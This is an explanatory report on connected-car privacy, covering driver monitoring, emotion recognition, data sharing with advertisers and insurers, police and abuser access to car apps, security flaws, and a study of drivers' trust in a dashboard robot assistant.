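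One solution is to adjust the thresholds to each driver. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) tested this with a short calibration before driving, and accuracy rose by 2–3%. The same study used a neural network that classified eyes as open or closed with 99.1% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects drowsiness, since a driver can be dangerously tired with both eyes open. Calibration can also reduce privacy, because a car that saves the settings needs some way to identify the driver. Repeating the calibration on every trip would avoid this.

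*Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) reviewed earlier research and found several reports that drowsiness prediction was less accurate for people who wear glasses. Only 47% of the studies that monitored drivers' behaviour reported including participants with glasses, although 66% of Australians say they wear prescription glasses at least some of the time. Most studies used participants of a single ethnicity, and many did not report ethnicity.

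*Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) reports the most worrying result on skin tone. Drowsiness detection models trained on two public datasets were only 50% accurate on a more representative set of faces, no better than guessing. Models trained on a third dataset seemed to do well overall but consistently failed for some groups. These were research models from seven years ago, so the figures should not be applied to cars on sale now. Infrared cameras may also reduce the gap, since skin tones differ less in infrared than in visible light. Carmakers could show whether a gap remains by publishing error rates for different groups.

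Better training data would help, but *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that some researchers cannot publish their datasets because they contain people's faces. The study used an image-generating model to address failures in under-represented groups and reported better results for every group. Carmakers can instead collect images from customers who agree to share them, as Rivian does. This should make the software fairer only if those customers are varied enough.

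Unequal accuracy would make the false alarm problem worse. If the system in the earlier example wrongly flagged 4% of alert minutes for drivers with glasses, about 19% of the alarms they received would be correct. An alert driver with glasses would get 720 false alarms in 300 hours, twice as many as one without glasses.

### Does monitoring make driving safer?

There is reasonable evidence that these systems can detect distraction and get drivers to look up. In tests a few years ago, Consumer Reports found that they worked reliably with different drivers, at night, and when drivers wore masks or sunglasses. Jake Fisher, who runs its car testing, concluded that they were effective and worth using with automated steering and speed control, but thought that detecting drunk drivers would need more research.

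It is much less certain that driver-monitoring cameras prevent crashes. A comparison of crash records from cars with and without Super Cruise found no clear difference in risk. The comparison can't isolate the camera's effect, because Super Cruise also steers the car. Drivers may pay less attention while the car drives itself, and monitoring could offset that. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving when using this kind of automation.

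The two Ford crashes show how much the details of driver monitoring matter. In San Antonio, the Ford driver got warnings 29 and 8 seconds before hitting a stationary car, whose driver died. In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second, and otherwise at the central screen. Ford's system reset its five-second timer whenever it detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds, so it rated him as attentive until the crash.

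To address this weakness, Euro NCAP's rules for top safety ratings require a system to add up short glances away from the road and react when a driver has looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A system that met Euro NCAP's standard would therefore probably have warned him again, though nobody can know whether he would have reacted in time.

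In Philadelphia, two people died after a driver who had been drinking hit their stationary cars. She was probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel, in her line of sight to the road. Investigators recreated this with another driver in the same model of car. Each time he looked at the phone, Ford's driver-monitoring system classified him as looking through the windscreen. It was also not designed to detect impairment.

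Technology that stopped people from driving drunk could prevent more than 9,000 deaths a year in the United States, about a quarter of all road deaths, according to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. This estimate assumes that the technology works, and stopping drunk driving is much harder than detecting a glance at a screen. The potential to save lives is a strong reason to develop the technology, and cars could use it without sending anyone a record of the result.

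### Inferring feelings from faces and voices

Emotion recognition often starts with the same facial landmarks as drowsiness detection. Software measures movements such as a lowered brow or raised lip corners, and a model estimates how likely each emotion is. Voice analysis uses cues such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. The New World reports that Polestar works with Smart Eye, a Swedish company that wants its systems to also analyse the facial expressions of everyone in the car. Smart Eye owns Affectiva, which specialises in emotion recognition. EU law restricts some uses of emotion recognition.

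The main scientific objection is that expressions do not reliably reveal feelings. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found that the way people express an emotion often varies with the person, the culture and the situation. The same expression can also accompany different emotions, or none. Someone may scowl because of anger, concentration or a headache. Cars add complications, since drivers squint into the sun and raise their voices over road noise.

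The training data makes this worse because models often learn from pictures of actors or pictures that other people have labelled. A model trained on such labels can become very good at predicting who looks angry to an observer without becoming better at detecting who is angry.

Developers usually reply that modern systems combine facial expressions with voice, posture and context, follow changes over time, and train on people from many countries. Some also say that they only classify expressions and leave others to draw conclusions about feelings. These points are fair, since software can detect a smile quite accurately and context should help to explain it.

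Combining several signals doesn't solve the problem if the labels are still observers' guesses about what drivers feel. Averaging over time removes brief errors but not a consistent misreading of someone's face. To test their systems properly, developers would need to compare the results with what drivers report feeling on real journeys. These reports are imperfect, but they would be a better test than an observer's opinion. Drowsiness is easier to verify because researchers can check whether someone's eyes closed or the car drifted out of its lane.

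In the example trip to the cancer clinic, the friend might smile to reassure the child in the back seat. The software could detect the smile correctly and still record that the friend was happy.

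## Which companies receive data from cars and their apps

The owner of the Chevrolet in the example trip probably has the myChevrolet companion app, which can unlock the car and show its location. In September 2026, researchers at Northeastern University, working with Consumer Reports, published evidence that this app sent outside companies the car's VIN together with an email address or location data. Their study, *Automatic Transmission*, is the best evidence so far of where data from cars go, but it shows much less about what the data contain and does not establish whether any car sent audio or video from the cabin.

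### What the researchers did and found

*Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (Walford, 2026) describes how the researchers parked 21 US-market cars, one at a time, in a tent that blocked radio signals. Each car joined a Wi-Fi network that logged its outgoing traffic. The cars were from model years 2022 to 2025, and many were electric because running an engine in a closed tent would be dangerous. The team also collected data while driving at moderate speeds, and while accelerating hard, braking suddenly and swerving to imitate reckless driving.

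The researchers then logged in to 30 companion apps and used every function they could. They accepted all the terms and conditions, assuming that a driver who wanted everything to work would do the same. That seems realistic, but it means the results don't show how much traffic stops when an owner refuses the terms.

The main results were:

- 19 of the 21 cars contacted at least one third party over Wi-Fi.
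- 28 of the 30 apps sent data to at least one advertising or analytics company.
- Seven of the 30 apps sent outside companies identifying information, such as a VIN, an email address or a precise location.

Clark (2026) reports in *New Cars Are Spying On You* that using a car's app roughly doubled the number of advertising and tracking companies involved, on average. Some apps added more than 20 third-party contacts.

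*Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* (Smalley, 2026) appears to overstate the first result by describing it as 19 of 21 manufacturers widely sharing customers' private data. Clark and Walford both count vehicles, not manufacturers, and a third party may only be supplying maps or storage. Three of the cars, the Mercedes-Benz EQS, the Range Rover and the Buick Envista, contacted outside domains but produced no advertising or tracking traffic, which seems to leave at most 16 cars that contacted advertising or tracking companies.

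The cars that contacted the most such companies were the Cadillac Lyriq, Chevrolet Blazer, Lucid Air, Tesla Model 3 and Tesla Cybertruck. Walford concludes that carmakers choose this behaviour and that connected cars don't require it. GM's results support this, since the company makes the Lyriq and the Blazer but also the Envista, which contacted fewer. However, an Envista owner may lose much of the benefit by installing the myBuick app, one of four GM apps that shared VINs along with an email address or location data. The HondaLink, MyNissan and Lincoln apps did the same.

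The recipients included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap and Yahoo, and analytics and marketing firms such as Adobe. Some of them have two roles. Google, for example, supplies the Android Automotive operating system for the screens in many cars, and it also runs auctions in which advertisers compete to reach particular kinds of people. A connection to Google might therefore carry a map request, information useful for advertising, or both, and which of these it carries can't be determined from the destination alone.

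### Why a VIN and an email address identify a person

A VIN identifies a car, but someone who has only the VIN may not know who owns the car, let alone who is driving it. People use the same email address for shops, social media and loyalty cards, so data brokers, which compile and sell information about people, can use it to match records from all these places.

Suppose an app sends an analytics company a car's vehicle identification number (VIN) and the owner's email address in one message. The company finds an existing profile with that address and adds the VIN to it. A week later, it receives a second message with the same VIN and the car's location but no email address. It can still add the location to the owner's profile, because the first message linked the VIN to the email address. The company can identify the owner in every later record with that VIN, and in any earlier ones it has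 kept.

Replacing the email address with a scrambled code would do little to protect privacy, because two companies that use the same standard method to calculate the code get the same result for the same address and can still match their records.

According to Walford, the researchers considered the combination of a VIN with a second identifier their most worrying finding. They showed that outside companies received the information needed for a match, but not that any of them made one. If one did, the owner's profile might show regular visits to a cancer clinic. The friend's illness would then be attributed to the owner in a second set of records, which the owner would have even less chance of finding and correcting than the assistant's log.

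### What the tests could not show

Laskov (2026) points out in *A car hacker's gold mine for connected cars* that most of the traffic was encrypted. Someone watching an encrypted connection can usually see which server a car contacts, when, and how much data it sends, but not its contents. Apps are often easier to study because researchers can install their own security certificate on a phone and decrypt the traffic, which cars rarely allow. That may be why the detailed findings about identifying information concern apps, although Consumer Reports' headline, *Your Car Is Sharing Data With Big Tech Companies, Study Finds* (2026), is about cars.

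Even decrypted data can be hard to interpret. *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (2024) decrypted traffic from cars' built-in software, but much of it was in a compact format that doesn't label its contents. The study could not extract anything meaningful from that part, and it found no privacy concerns in the text that was readable. One carmaker's apps, including its analytics app, each sent tens to hundreds of megabytes while media was playing.

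A 100-megabyte upload could contain about nine hours of speech, compressed to 24 kilobits per second, or a long list of software errors. The size of an upload is therefore not enough to determine whether a car is sending recordings.

It is also unclear whether the Northeastern team captured mobile data. Laskov writes that the team analysed both Wi-Fi and mobile communications, while Walford and Clark mention only Wi-Fi. If the team captured only Wi-Fi, it missed everything that the cars sent solely through their own mobile connections, and its counts are minimums. It could have missed a lot, since recent cars have always-on internet connections, as Gillespie and Wilson (2024) noted in an earlier Northeastern paper on the same problem. Researchers could capture this data by connecting the car to a private mobile base station in a shielded space.

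The tests therefore did not find cabin recordings going to advertisers, but they did not rule it out. Cloud-based assistants send speech out of the car to the company that answers the request, but this does not show whether anyone then passes it on for advertising.

### What carmakers' policies allow

Before these tests, much of the public debate relied on carmakers' privacy policies. The best-known example is the Mozilla Foundation's 2023 review. Mozilla concluded that all 25 car brands it reviewed collected more personal data than necessary and used it for purposes beyond running the car and dealing with the customer, a complaint it also made about 63% of the mental health apps it reviewed that year. Nineteen of the car brands said they could sell personal data.

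Cars ranked last for privacy among more than a dozen types of product that Mozilla had studied since 2017, including smart speakers and reproductive-health apps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Wiretaps on wheels'* (2023). Jen Caltrider, who led the research, noted that cars have microphones and cameras and that people have sensitive conversations in them. *What Are Cars Collecting?*, by Moore, Yamagishi and colleagues, later examined the US policies of 17 manufacturers and found that carmakers may collect location, biometric identifiers and audio from inside the car, and that the disclosures were often vague or inconsistent.

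A carmaker's privacy policy lists data that the company "may collect", which can include data it never collects. Lawyers have good reason to write these policies broadly, because a policy has to cover many models as well as functions that don't exist yet. Mercedes-Benz told Mozilla that it could not give "universal answers" to a standard set of questions, and Rykov thought this was partly fair. The company failed Mozilla's review, as did every other carmaker reviewed, but its EQS was one of the three cars that sent no advertising traffic in the Northeastern tests.

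Privacy policies can also make data sharing sound more limited than it is. Few people who read that a carmaker works with "service providers" would guess that a car or its app might contact Pinterest or Snap. A buyer would need both the policy, which describes what the carmaker may collect and share, and traffic tests, which show which companies the car or app contacts. For cabin audio, the only evidence comes from policies. Some allow the carmaker to collect it, but nobody has shown that carmakers send it to advertisers.

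### How driving data from GM cars reached insurers

The best-documented case of harm from car data involves General Motors. The data went through several companies before affecting what people paid for insurance:

1. **The car recorded each trip.** GM collected information about driving, such as hard braking and speeding, and precise locations. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said GM recorded locations as often as every three seconds. That is 1,200 locations in an hour of driving.
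2. **The owner agreed, or seemed to.** When customers signed up for OnStar, GM's connected-car service, the enrolment process encouraged them to join Smart Driver, a feature for assessing their own driving. The FTC alleged that GM did not clearly disclose that it would sell the data. It also said the process was so confusing that some people did not realise they had joined.
3. **GM sold the data.** The buyers included LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, data brokers that supply reports to insurers.
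4. **Insurers used the reports.** According to the FTC, they used them to set prices and to refuse cover.

Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported in March 2024 on a Chevrolet Bolt driver whose car insurance premium had risen by 21%. He asked LexisNexis for his file and received 258 pages. More than half of them listed trips that he or his wife had taken over six months, with times, distances and counts of speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration. The file did not show where they had gone. A count of hard braking also cannot show whether the driver was careless or braked to avoid hitting a child.

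Customers sued within days of the article. Some affected customers saw their premiums double, according to Dealership Guy, a newsletter for car dealers. GM ended Smart Driver in 2024 and stopped sending data to both brokers.

Other carmakers had sold driving data. The US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey reported in 2024 that Verisk had paid Hyundai about $1.04 million for data from 1.7 million cars, or roughly 61 cents per car. Honda received less than 30 cents per car. A premium increase could cost a driver hundreds of times what the carmaker earned from their data.

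A reasonable argument for basing premiums on driving is that braking and speeding probably predict crashes better than age or postcode, so careful drivers could pay less. Many insurers offer this openly, and customers can decide whether the discount is worth it. GM's customers could not make that choice if they did not know about the data sales.

The FTC announced its case in January 2025 and finalized its order against GM in January 2026. The order bans GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that covers brokers such as LexisNexis. For 20 years, GM must also get clear consent before it collects or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and must let people in the US obtain and delete their data. GM settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's claims.

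California reached its own settlement with GM in May 2026. GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, the largest amount so far under the state's consumer privacy law, according to Auto Connected Car News. The settlement also bars GM from passing drivers' data to data brokers or credit reporting agencies for five years, Smalley reports.

The Northeastern results show that data can still leave the car by other routes if a company stops selling it to insurers' data suppliers. They do not show that GM broke either agreement, because the researchers had accepted all of GM's terms, the five-year bans do not cover every advertising or analytics company, and the tests may have taken place before the agreements.

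The FTC's case concerned location and driving data, and the agency did not allege that GM sold audio or video from the cabin. However, the first three steps could work the same way for cabin data. A log of how often a driver looked at a phone would probably interest insurers more than a count of hard braking.

### Advertising based on conversations

The idea of a car that listens to conversations to choose adverts comes mainly from a Ford patent application, which the US patent office published in August 2024. It describes selecting adverts using the car's location, speed and destination, and what people in the car say to each other. The system could look for words that suggest where they are going, and adjust how many adverts it plays according to how they react.

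Ford replied that companies routinely apply for patents to protect new ideas, and that an application does not indicate Ford's product plans. There is no good evidence that Ford or any other carmaker has sold a car that does this.

Some cars have already shown adverts on their screens without listening to occupants. In early 2025, some Jeep owners complained that full-screen promotions for extended warranties appeared when their cars stopped. Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, said a software fault had prevented people from dismissing them permanently. A carmaker only needs to know the car's age and when its warranty ends to choose such an advert.

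A company could target advertising using what people ask an in-car assistant, without monitoring their private conversations. These requests are already text, and one such as "find me a cancer clinic" reveals more than most overheard remarks. Whether this happens depends on the terms of both the carmaker and the assistant's supplier.

Drivers also have trouble recognising this kind of advertising. If the owner gets an advert for health insurance after talking about the friend's illness, it will look as though the car was listening, but there are other possible explanations. The owner's phone was also at the clinic, the companion app may have shared the car's location, and the owner may have searched for the clinic the night before. The advert might also be a coincidence, since people see many adverts and remember the uncanny ones.

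### How carmakers have responded

Carmakers told Consumer Reports that they share data only when drivers opt in. Consumer Reports replied that drivers often don't know what they are agreeing to, and that some carmakers warn drivers that the vehicle may not work if they refuse. The GM case partly supports this objection, because an enrolment process can record consent from people who don't know they gave it. The EU has different rules on whether agreement under such conditions counts as consent.

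Many carmakers also said that their contracts bar some data recipients from using or selling the data independently. These contracts may mean that many of the transfers in the Northeastern study are less harmful than the list of recipients suggests, but drivers can't see the contracts or check whether anyone follows them.

Smalley reports that several carmakers blamed web pages that open from links inside their apps, where other companies can place cookies and pixels. A cookie is a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser, and a pixel is a tiny, invisible image that reports a visit to the company that hosts it. The carmakers' explanation is plausible for some of the traffic, but they chose to link to these pages, and an owner who taps "book a service" has no reason to think they have left the app.

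The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade association, makes the broader defence that most data never leave the car, citing the constant exchanges between the computers that control steering, braking and acceleration. It adds that some services have to send data, such as automatic crash notification, which directs emergency crews to the scene. Both statements are true, but neither is a reason to send an advertising company a VIN and an email address.

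Honda gave the most practical response when Consumer Reports told it about the findings. It instructed an analytics and tracking vendor to delete all the location data the vendor had received and to stop sharing such data with third parties. If HondaLink still works as well as before, the app did not need that sharing to serve its users.

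## How employees, police, abusers and hackers gain access

The advertising and analytics companies in the Northeastern study received data because a carmaker's software sent it to them. Other people get data, or control of a car, that the carmaker never meant them to have, and police can demand data. Most documented cases involve a car's location or remote controls, and only two of the cases below involve listening to people in the cabin.

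| Case | Who gained access | What they obtained | Cabin data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2019–2022 | Employees | Customers' videos and images | Apparently not; the known examples show scenes outside the car |
| US assistance service, decided in 2003 | FBI | Live conversations | Yes |
| Tesla, Florida | Police, through a victim's app | Location | No |
| Tesla, Sydney, 2025 | Ex-partner | Control of speed, heating and locks | No |
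| BMW, US, reported in 2026 | Ex-husband | Location; control of windows, boot and engine | No |
| Volkswagen Group, 2024 | Journalists and security researchers | Location and account data | No |
| Subaru, reported in 2025 | Security researchers | Location history, account data, remote control | No |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Security researchers | Conversations, location, remote control | Yes, in a demonstration |

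### Employees who look at recordings

Carmakers train driver-assistance software to recognise pedestrians and road signs using images that people have labelled, so they need staff who can look at customers' recordings. Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that groups of workers privately shared customers' videos and images on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022, according to The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023).

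Fortune (2023) reported that one former Tesla employee said staff could see into people's garages, and that one video apparently showed a naked man approaching a car. Latin Times describes a video of a crash that threw a small child off a bike, which a former worker said spread "like wildfire" through Tesla's office in San Mateo, California. Employees also turned harmless pictures of dogs and road signs into memes. Some posts reached two people and others reached hundreds. Popular Science's *Tesla employees allegedly viewed and joked about drivers' car camera footage* adds that workers viewed images from a car belonging to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive.

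These examples seem to come from the car's exterior cameras. They are good evidence of how a carmaker's staff may treat sensitive recordings, but not of anyone at Tesla watching people in the cabin.

Tesla's privacy notice said that camera recordings stayed anonymous and were not linked to the customer or the car. Seven former employees disputed this, telling Reuters that a program they used at work could show where a recording was made, which might reveal the owner's home. Removing the name from a video also does not stop an employee from sharing it, and a neighbour may recognise a garage shown in it.

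A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action the day after Reuters published its report, according to *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (Mollman, 2023). US senators Markey and Blumenthal asked Tesla why its policy and technical measures had failed to prevent the sharing and whether executives had known about it. A stricter policy alone would probably not have prevented the sharing. Sharing becomes harder, and much easier to trace, if employees can open only the clips assigned to them and the system logs every viewing. The same precautions make sense for spoken requests, since human reviewers see some of people's conversations with Gemini.

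### When carmakers give data to police

In the United States, a judge must approve a warrant, but agencies can issue many subpoenas without a judge's approval. Carmakers promised in 2014 to require a warrant or court order before handing over location data, except in emergencies or with the customer's consent. When Wyden and Markey (2024) asked carmakers what they did in practice, eight said they would release location data in response to a subpoena: Toyota, Nissan, Subaru, Volkswagen, BMW, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz and Kia. Volkswagen did so only for six days of data or less. GM, Honda, Ford, Tesla and Stellantis required a warrant.

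How much a carmaker stores can matter more than which document it asks for:

| Carmaker | What US agencies needed in 2024 | Location data the carmaker said it held |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | Warrant | Up to 7 years |
| Hyundai | Warrant or other court order | Up to 15 years |
| Mercedes-Benz | Subpoena | Only the last place the car parked |
| Tesla | Warrant | Only after a serious safety event, such as a crash |
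| Toyota | Subpoena | Up to 10 years |

Honda required a warrant and Mercedes-Benz only a subpoena, but an agency could learn far more from Honda. The senators concluded that not collecting or storing location data was by far the most important thing a carmaker could do for privacy.

Only Tesla had a policy of telling customers about these demands, unless a court forbade it. Defendants will usually learn where the evidence came from, but a driver whom police investigate and never charge may not find out. The senators asked the FTC to investigate the eight companies for deceiving customers. Ford had already begun to require a warrant after discussions with Wyden's office.

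The senators' survey covered only location data. In their letter, they note that US agencies need a warrant for the contents of emails and for private photos in the cloud, so recordings of conversations with an assistant should get at least as much protection. However, courts can order a company to help police listen in on a car in real time.

### The FBI and the stolen-car microphone

In 2003, a US federal appeals court decided a case involving a car with an assistance service that connected the driver to a call centre for emergencies, directions and breakdowns, and could also help recover the car if it was stolen. In the majority opinion for *In the Matter of the Application of the United States*, Judge Berzon (2003) explained how the recovery mode worked. The company sent a signal to the car, the car phoned the company, and whoever answered could hear the people inside, who got no sign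 that the line was open.

The FBI obtained a series of 30-day court orders that required the company to let agents listen. The company obeyed the first order and contested the later ones, but complied with those too while it appealed. The opinion does not name the company. GM's OnStar said it was not involved, and The Register (2003) reported that court records strongly suggested the company was a competitor, ATX Technologies.

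The court accepted most of the government's argument. Both sides agreed that people in a car reasonably expect their conversations to be private, but the law lets a judge authorise eavesdropping if there is good evidence of a crime, and order certain companies to help. The court held that this company was one of them, because it served the driver and only it could open the line.

Two of the three judges ruled against the FBI on a narrower point, finding the order unlawful because the eavesdropping disabled almost all of the customer's service. The law requires a company to help with "a minimum of interference" with that service. If a driver pressed the emergency button, the car only played a tone on the FBI's line, and an agent might not have been listening.

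The third judge, Richard Tallman, argued that "a minimum" means the least interference that still allows police to listen, even if that is a lot. He also pointed out that nobody in the car was known to have tried to use the service during the surveillance. His reading fits the dictionary better, but the majority's has a practical basis, because a driver who has paid for emergency help could crash and get none.

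The ruling gives limited protection to people who use a modern assistant. The majority noted that the company might be able to redesign its system so that surveillance did not interrupt other services. A current car can send audio over its internet connection while giving directions, so a carmaker may not be able to make the objection that succeeded in 2003.

More recently, government investigators have obtained cabin images, as the NTSB did after the two Ford crashes. Police have also sought video from cars' exterior cameras. In 2024, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that police in Oakland, California, had asked judges for permission to tow Teslas that might have filmed a crime.

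Police can sometimes locate a car without the carmaker's help. Officers in West Melbourne, Florida, found and arrested a man accused of domestic violence after the victim used an app linked to his Tesla, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Tesla app helps police track down domestic violence suspect*. The officers obtained only the car's location. Abusers have used the same kind of app to follow their victims.

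### How partners and ex-partners use companion apps

A companion app usually works from anywhere, because it sends commands through the carmaker's servers. The servers check that the account has permission to control the car, but not whether the driver wants this person to do so. An abuser may have permission because they bought the car or set up the app when the relationship was going well.

In a 2019 Australian case, a man had helped his girlfriend of six months buy a Land Rover, which gave him access to the VIN he used to set up an app that tracked her. He pleaded guilty to stalking, as W24's *Woman's ex-boyfriend used app to track her movements* (2019) reports. A VIN is a poor credential because on many cars anyone can read it through the windscreen.

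Remote control can be as frightening as tracking. In November 2025, a woman in Sydney found that her Tesla had a new "parental control" profile, which gave her ex-partner control of the car through the app. A few days later, he shouted at her, "I am in your car. I am in your maps." Over the following week, he repeatedly made the cabin extremely hot or cold. He also switched on Valet Mode, which limited the car to 40 km/h and made it dangerous to drive in traffic. Tech Times UK's *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks* (2026) reports that a court convicted him of 30 domestic violence offences in September 2026, including misusing the app. His sentence was two years and three months, with at least 15 months in prison.

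Victims can struggle to get a carmaker to cut off an abuser's access. An American woman, whom Forbes called Jane, said her ex-husband used BMW's app to track her, start the engine and open the windows in the rain. The car was not in his name. She said she had police reports, a protective order, her divorce decree and proof that she owned the car, but staff at a BMW dealership told her they couldn't remove him. They suggested only that she buy another car, which she did after paying off the $10,000 she still owed on the BMW.

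BMW replied that it had a procedure for such cases and no record of anyone from her area contacting its support line, and that dealerships operate independently. In its published US guidance, BMW says it can remove someone's access within two business days of receiving the necessary documents, according to Tech Times UK's *Woman Says Ex Used BMW's App to Stalk Her* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a frightened customer will probably go to the dealership, and BMW's procedure won't help her if the staff there don't know about it.

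The problem is harder when the abuser owns the car. Jalopnik's *Tesla Tech Allowed An Abusive Husband To Break A Restraining Order* describes a lawsuit against Tesla by a San Francisco woman who had a restraining order against her husband. Tesla's records listed him as the primary owner of the Model X they shared, and according to the lawsuit, he could still track it and open its doors. A police report says he once threatened her with a baseball bat, and later left the bat on the back seat while she was out. She lost the case.

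Even when a carmaker ends someone's access to a car, the victim may not know. A woman who asked Mercedes-Benz to end another person's access told WSB-TV that the company never confirmed it had done so, and that as far as she knew it hadn't. Mercedes-Benz said its policies on customer information kept it from giving details. Policies meant to protect privacy may therefore have left her unsure whether someone was still tracking her.

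### How common this is, and what apps can do

Nobody has a good estimate of how often smart-car abuse happens. The Star's *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* (2023) reports that Reuters examined the San Francisco case and a second one in 2023 but could not measure how widespread the problem is. Crivellaro's *Smart cars being weaponised in domestic violence cases* reports that Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, received 400 calls for help and 20,000 requests for information about such abuse in a year. Many of the information requests may have come from support workers or worried relatives, so they are not a count of victims. Some victims also never learn that a car has been sending out data about them.

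Researchers at the University of New South Wales examined 15 car brands in Australia for *No Safe Distance*, a November 2026 report. Based on the report's percentages, the features that an abuser could use included remote unlocking or access (13 brands), remote control of lights and climate (12), and alerts when a car leaves an area that the app's user has drawn on a map (nine).

Some of the cars also let app users see the people inside or around them, so an abuser could find out whom a victim is meeting, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026). An in-car assistant could also help an abuser stalk a victim, even without a camera. If an abusive ex-partner's Google account is still signed in to the car, a victim who asks Gemini for directions to a women's shelter could reveal its address to the ex-partner.

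### What would help victims

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, published *On the Road to Risk* in October 2026. It describes some progress through recent state laws, federal efforts and enforcement actions, but also major gaps in protection. One such law, passed by California in 2024, gives carmakers two business days to end an abuser's remote access after a valid request.

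The federal Safe Connections Act of 2022 helps survivors separate their phone line from an account they share with an abuser. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone services, has considered a similar rule for cars. EPIC (2024) and three other organisations urged the FCC to issue an order promptly and to require designs that are harder to abuse. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a trade association for carmakers, replied in comments to the FCC that the Act does not cover carmakers' privacy and data practices.

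The association preferred a new law and asked Congress for one in October 2024, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Automaker Group Calls for Domestic-Violence Survivor Protections* (2024). Kelley Blue Book's *Auto Industry Group Asks Congress to Act on Car Stalking* reports the association's claim that existing laws prevent carmakers from blocking a registered owner's access to the car's data, even in an emergency. This may excuse inaction when the abuser owns the car, as in the San Francisco case, but it doesn't explain a case like Jane's, in which the victim says she was the owner.

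People also disagree about how much proof a survivor should have to provide. EPIC and its allies argue that carmakers should only check a survivor's identity. Many survivors have no police report or restraining order, and trying to get one may put them in danger. The groups also think few people other than survivors would have a reason to use the process. The main risk of asking for so little proof is that an abuser could pose as the victim and lock the real victim out.

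The carmaker could reduce that risk by temporarily turning off tracking and remote commands for everyone on the account while it looks into the request, leaving the physical key working. A false request would leave the owner without an app for a few days, whereas waiting for documents on a genuine one could let the abuser follow the victim home. A suspension may still alert the abuser, so the victim should be able to choose when it starts.

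Better design could help people before they have to ask a carmaker for help. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, wants cars to keep activity logs that show who has used the app. Refuge now asks people arriving at its safe houses how they travelled and whether the car could be giving away their location. A switch inside the car that turned off all remote access would be quicker than asking the carmaker to do it. It would also let thieves turn off tracking, so carmakers would have to decide which risk matters more. Katharine Kemp, who co-wrote *No Safe Distance*, thinks carmakers should not offer some functions at all, because they are so dangerous and have so little benefit.

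### Leaks and intrusions

An outsider who gets into a carmaker's systems can reach many cars at once. In December 2024, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas accessible online for months. For about 460,000 of the cars, the data included precise locations, some to within 10 centimetres. Reporters could connect some records to owners' names and contact details. Published accounts of the leak do not mention cabin audio or video.

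Cariad had failed to protect the credentials for its cloud storage. A whistleblower told Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, and the club informed Cariad. The company fixed the problem quickly and said it had no evidence that anyone else had taken the data. It had collected the data partly to improve batteries and charging, which hardly requires locations precise enough to show which side of a driveway someone parks on. If Cariad had stored only rough locations, the same mistake would have done much less harm.

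In January 2025, the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a website that Subaru's employees used to manage its connected cars. The flaw gave the researchers access to customers' accounts, at least a year of a car's location history, and remote functions such as unlocking. Millions of cars in the United States, Canada and Japan were potentially open to the same attack. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of the researchers' report, and there was no sign that criminals had used it. Some employees could still look up customers' locations after the fix. Subaru told Wired that they needed this access, for example to direct emergency services to a crash.

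Neither case exposed what people said in their cars, but researchers from the security company PCAutomotive showed in April 2025 that an attack could. They took control of systems in a 2020 Nissan Leaf over the internet and could record conversations, track the car and operate functions including the doors and steering. They had told Nissan about the flaws well before presenting their work. Their demonstration is not evidence that anyone has eavesdropped on a Leaf owner this way.

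A carmaker can already send commands and software updates to its cars, so it doesn't need to break in. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) describes an experiment for the Australian television programme *Four Corners* on how someone could abuse this access. The security company used its own 2025 pickup from the Chinese carmaker BYD, with all available updates installed. It assumed the attacker had the manufacturer's access, so the experiment is not evidence that an outsider could get in or that BYD has ever misused its access.

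UniSC's *Are our cars spying on us?* reports that in 2026 a deputy head of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, warned politicians and public servants not to discuss classified information in any vehicle. She said that connected cars may bring additional risks, but her advice covered unconnected cars too. Even an old car with no built-in microphones can contain a hidden recorder or a passenger's hacked phone.

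## What people confide to companion-like assistants, and how assistants can influence them

Drivers also share personal information willingly, and they may share more with an assistant that seems like a companion. NIO's assistant NOMI has a small round head on the dashboard that turns towards whoever is speaking and shows facial expressions. Its name is meant to sound like "know me". People who have tried NOMI like it a great deal, but nobody has shown that its face makes them say more.

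### What drivers thought of a robot on the dashboard

Li, Urquhart and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Voice Assistants*, interviewed 30 people in China, Japan, the UK and the US who had used voice assistants in cars. NIO did not yet sell cars in the other three countries, so only the ten participants in China tried NOMI. They first gave it commands in a parked car, then drove for about 27 minutes past schools and through crowded streets. A blanket covered the robot for the first half of the route. The drivers took it off for the second half and rated both halves on a five-point scale:

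| Average rating | Robot covered | Robot visible |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant's responses | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.6 |
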